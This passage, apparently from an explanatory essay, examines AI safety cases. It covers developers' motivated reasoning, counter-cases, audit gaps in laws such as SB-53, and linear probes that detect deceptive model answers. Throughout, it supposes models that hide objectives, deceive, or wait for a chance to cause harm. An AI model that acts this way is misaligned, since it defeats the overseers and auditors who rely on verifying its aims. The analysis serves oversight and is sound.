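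*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a much higher standard for what it calls high assurance. Auditors would directly verify every material part of a safety case and monitor the company for several years, so no arrangement that began in October 2026 can meet that standard yet. AISI is not going to impose a standard. It warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, but says it wants to contribute to standards, not mandate them.

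### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to use the system. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may reason towards that conclusion instead of assessing the risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. In older industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

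Assurance 2.0 calls for counter-cases, in which people try to show that the system is unsafe. At the bank, a team could earn a bonus for every fraud it gets past the network. This reduces the bias, as long as the team doesn't report to the manager who wants to launch. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the concern raised by Feakins and colleagues by requiring documents during training. The guidelines also make the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. But those managers have strong reasons to want the run to continue, so an outside reviewer would be a better safeguard.

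Joshua Clymer, who has written about safety cases for AI, expects most of their value to come from helping researchers think more clearly. A company can gain that benefit even if its finished case persuades nobody else, but the benefit is a poor reason for outsiders to trust the case's conclusion.

### The audit gap

Outsiders may be unable to check some premises of a safety case, however honest its writers are. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and official guidelines increasingly rely on such premises, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks a hidden objective, for much the same reason as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

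Seth and Sankarapu rank the levels of access a reviewer can have, from seeing only a model's outputs, through documents and partial access to its internals, to full access and finally a place within a state's own oversight. A law's audit gap is the difference between the access its evidence requires and the access independent reviewers normally get. They examine 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, and discuss seven in detail. None of the seven closes the gap for all its claims. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest, because it breaks many requirements into separate tests. They rate California's SB-53 worst, because it kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the requirement for an outside safety assessment.

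Seth and Sankarapu's ratings involve a good deal of interpretation. One of their tables lists SB-53 as presupposing access to outputs and documents, while their diagram places its catastrophic-risk claims at partial access to internals or beyond. They also acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law by reporting on itself. A critic could reply that such a law requires paperwork rather than proof that something is absent, and that the gap is between what the paperwork shows and what people take it to show. Seth and Sankarapu would still have a point, since they call a claim fragile whenever the evidence doesn't support the inference people draw from it.

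Seth and Sankarapu propose giving less legal weight to tests of behaviour and letting reviewers look inside models. They cite a study of linear probes, which are simple formulas that detect a pattern in a network's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even this accuracy wouldn't establish that a model never deceives. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probes would miss up to five and flag about 10,000 honest answers. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap.

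They consider behavioural tests often adequate for safety cases that make narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or on a specific ability. The bank's case for transfers of up to £200 is of this kind, because it limits losses without making any claim about the network's aims. If the bank let an agent control every account, one decision could ruin thousands of customers, and the bank would need to know whether the agent was waiting for that opportunity.
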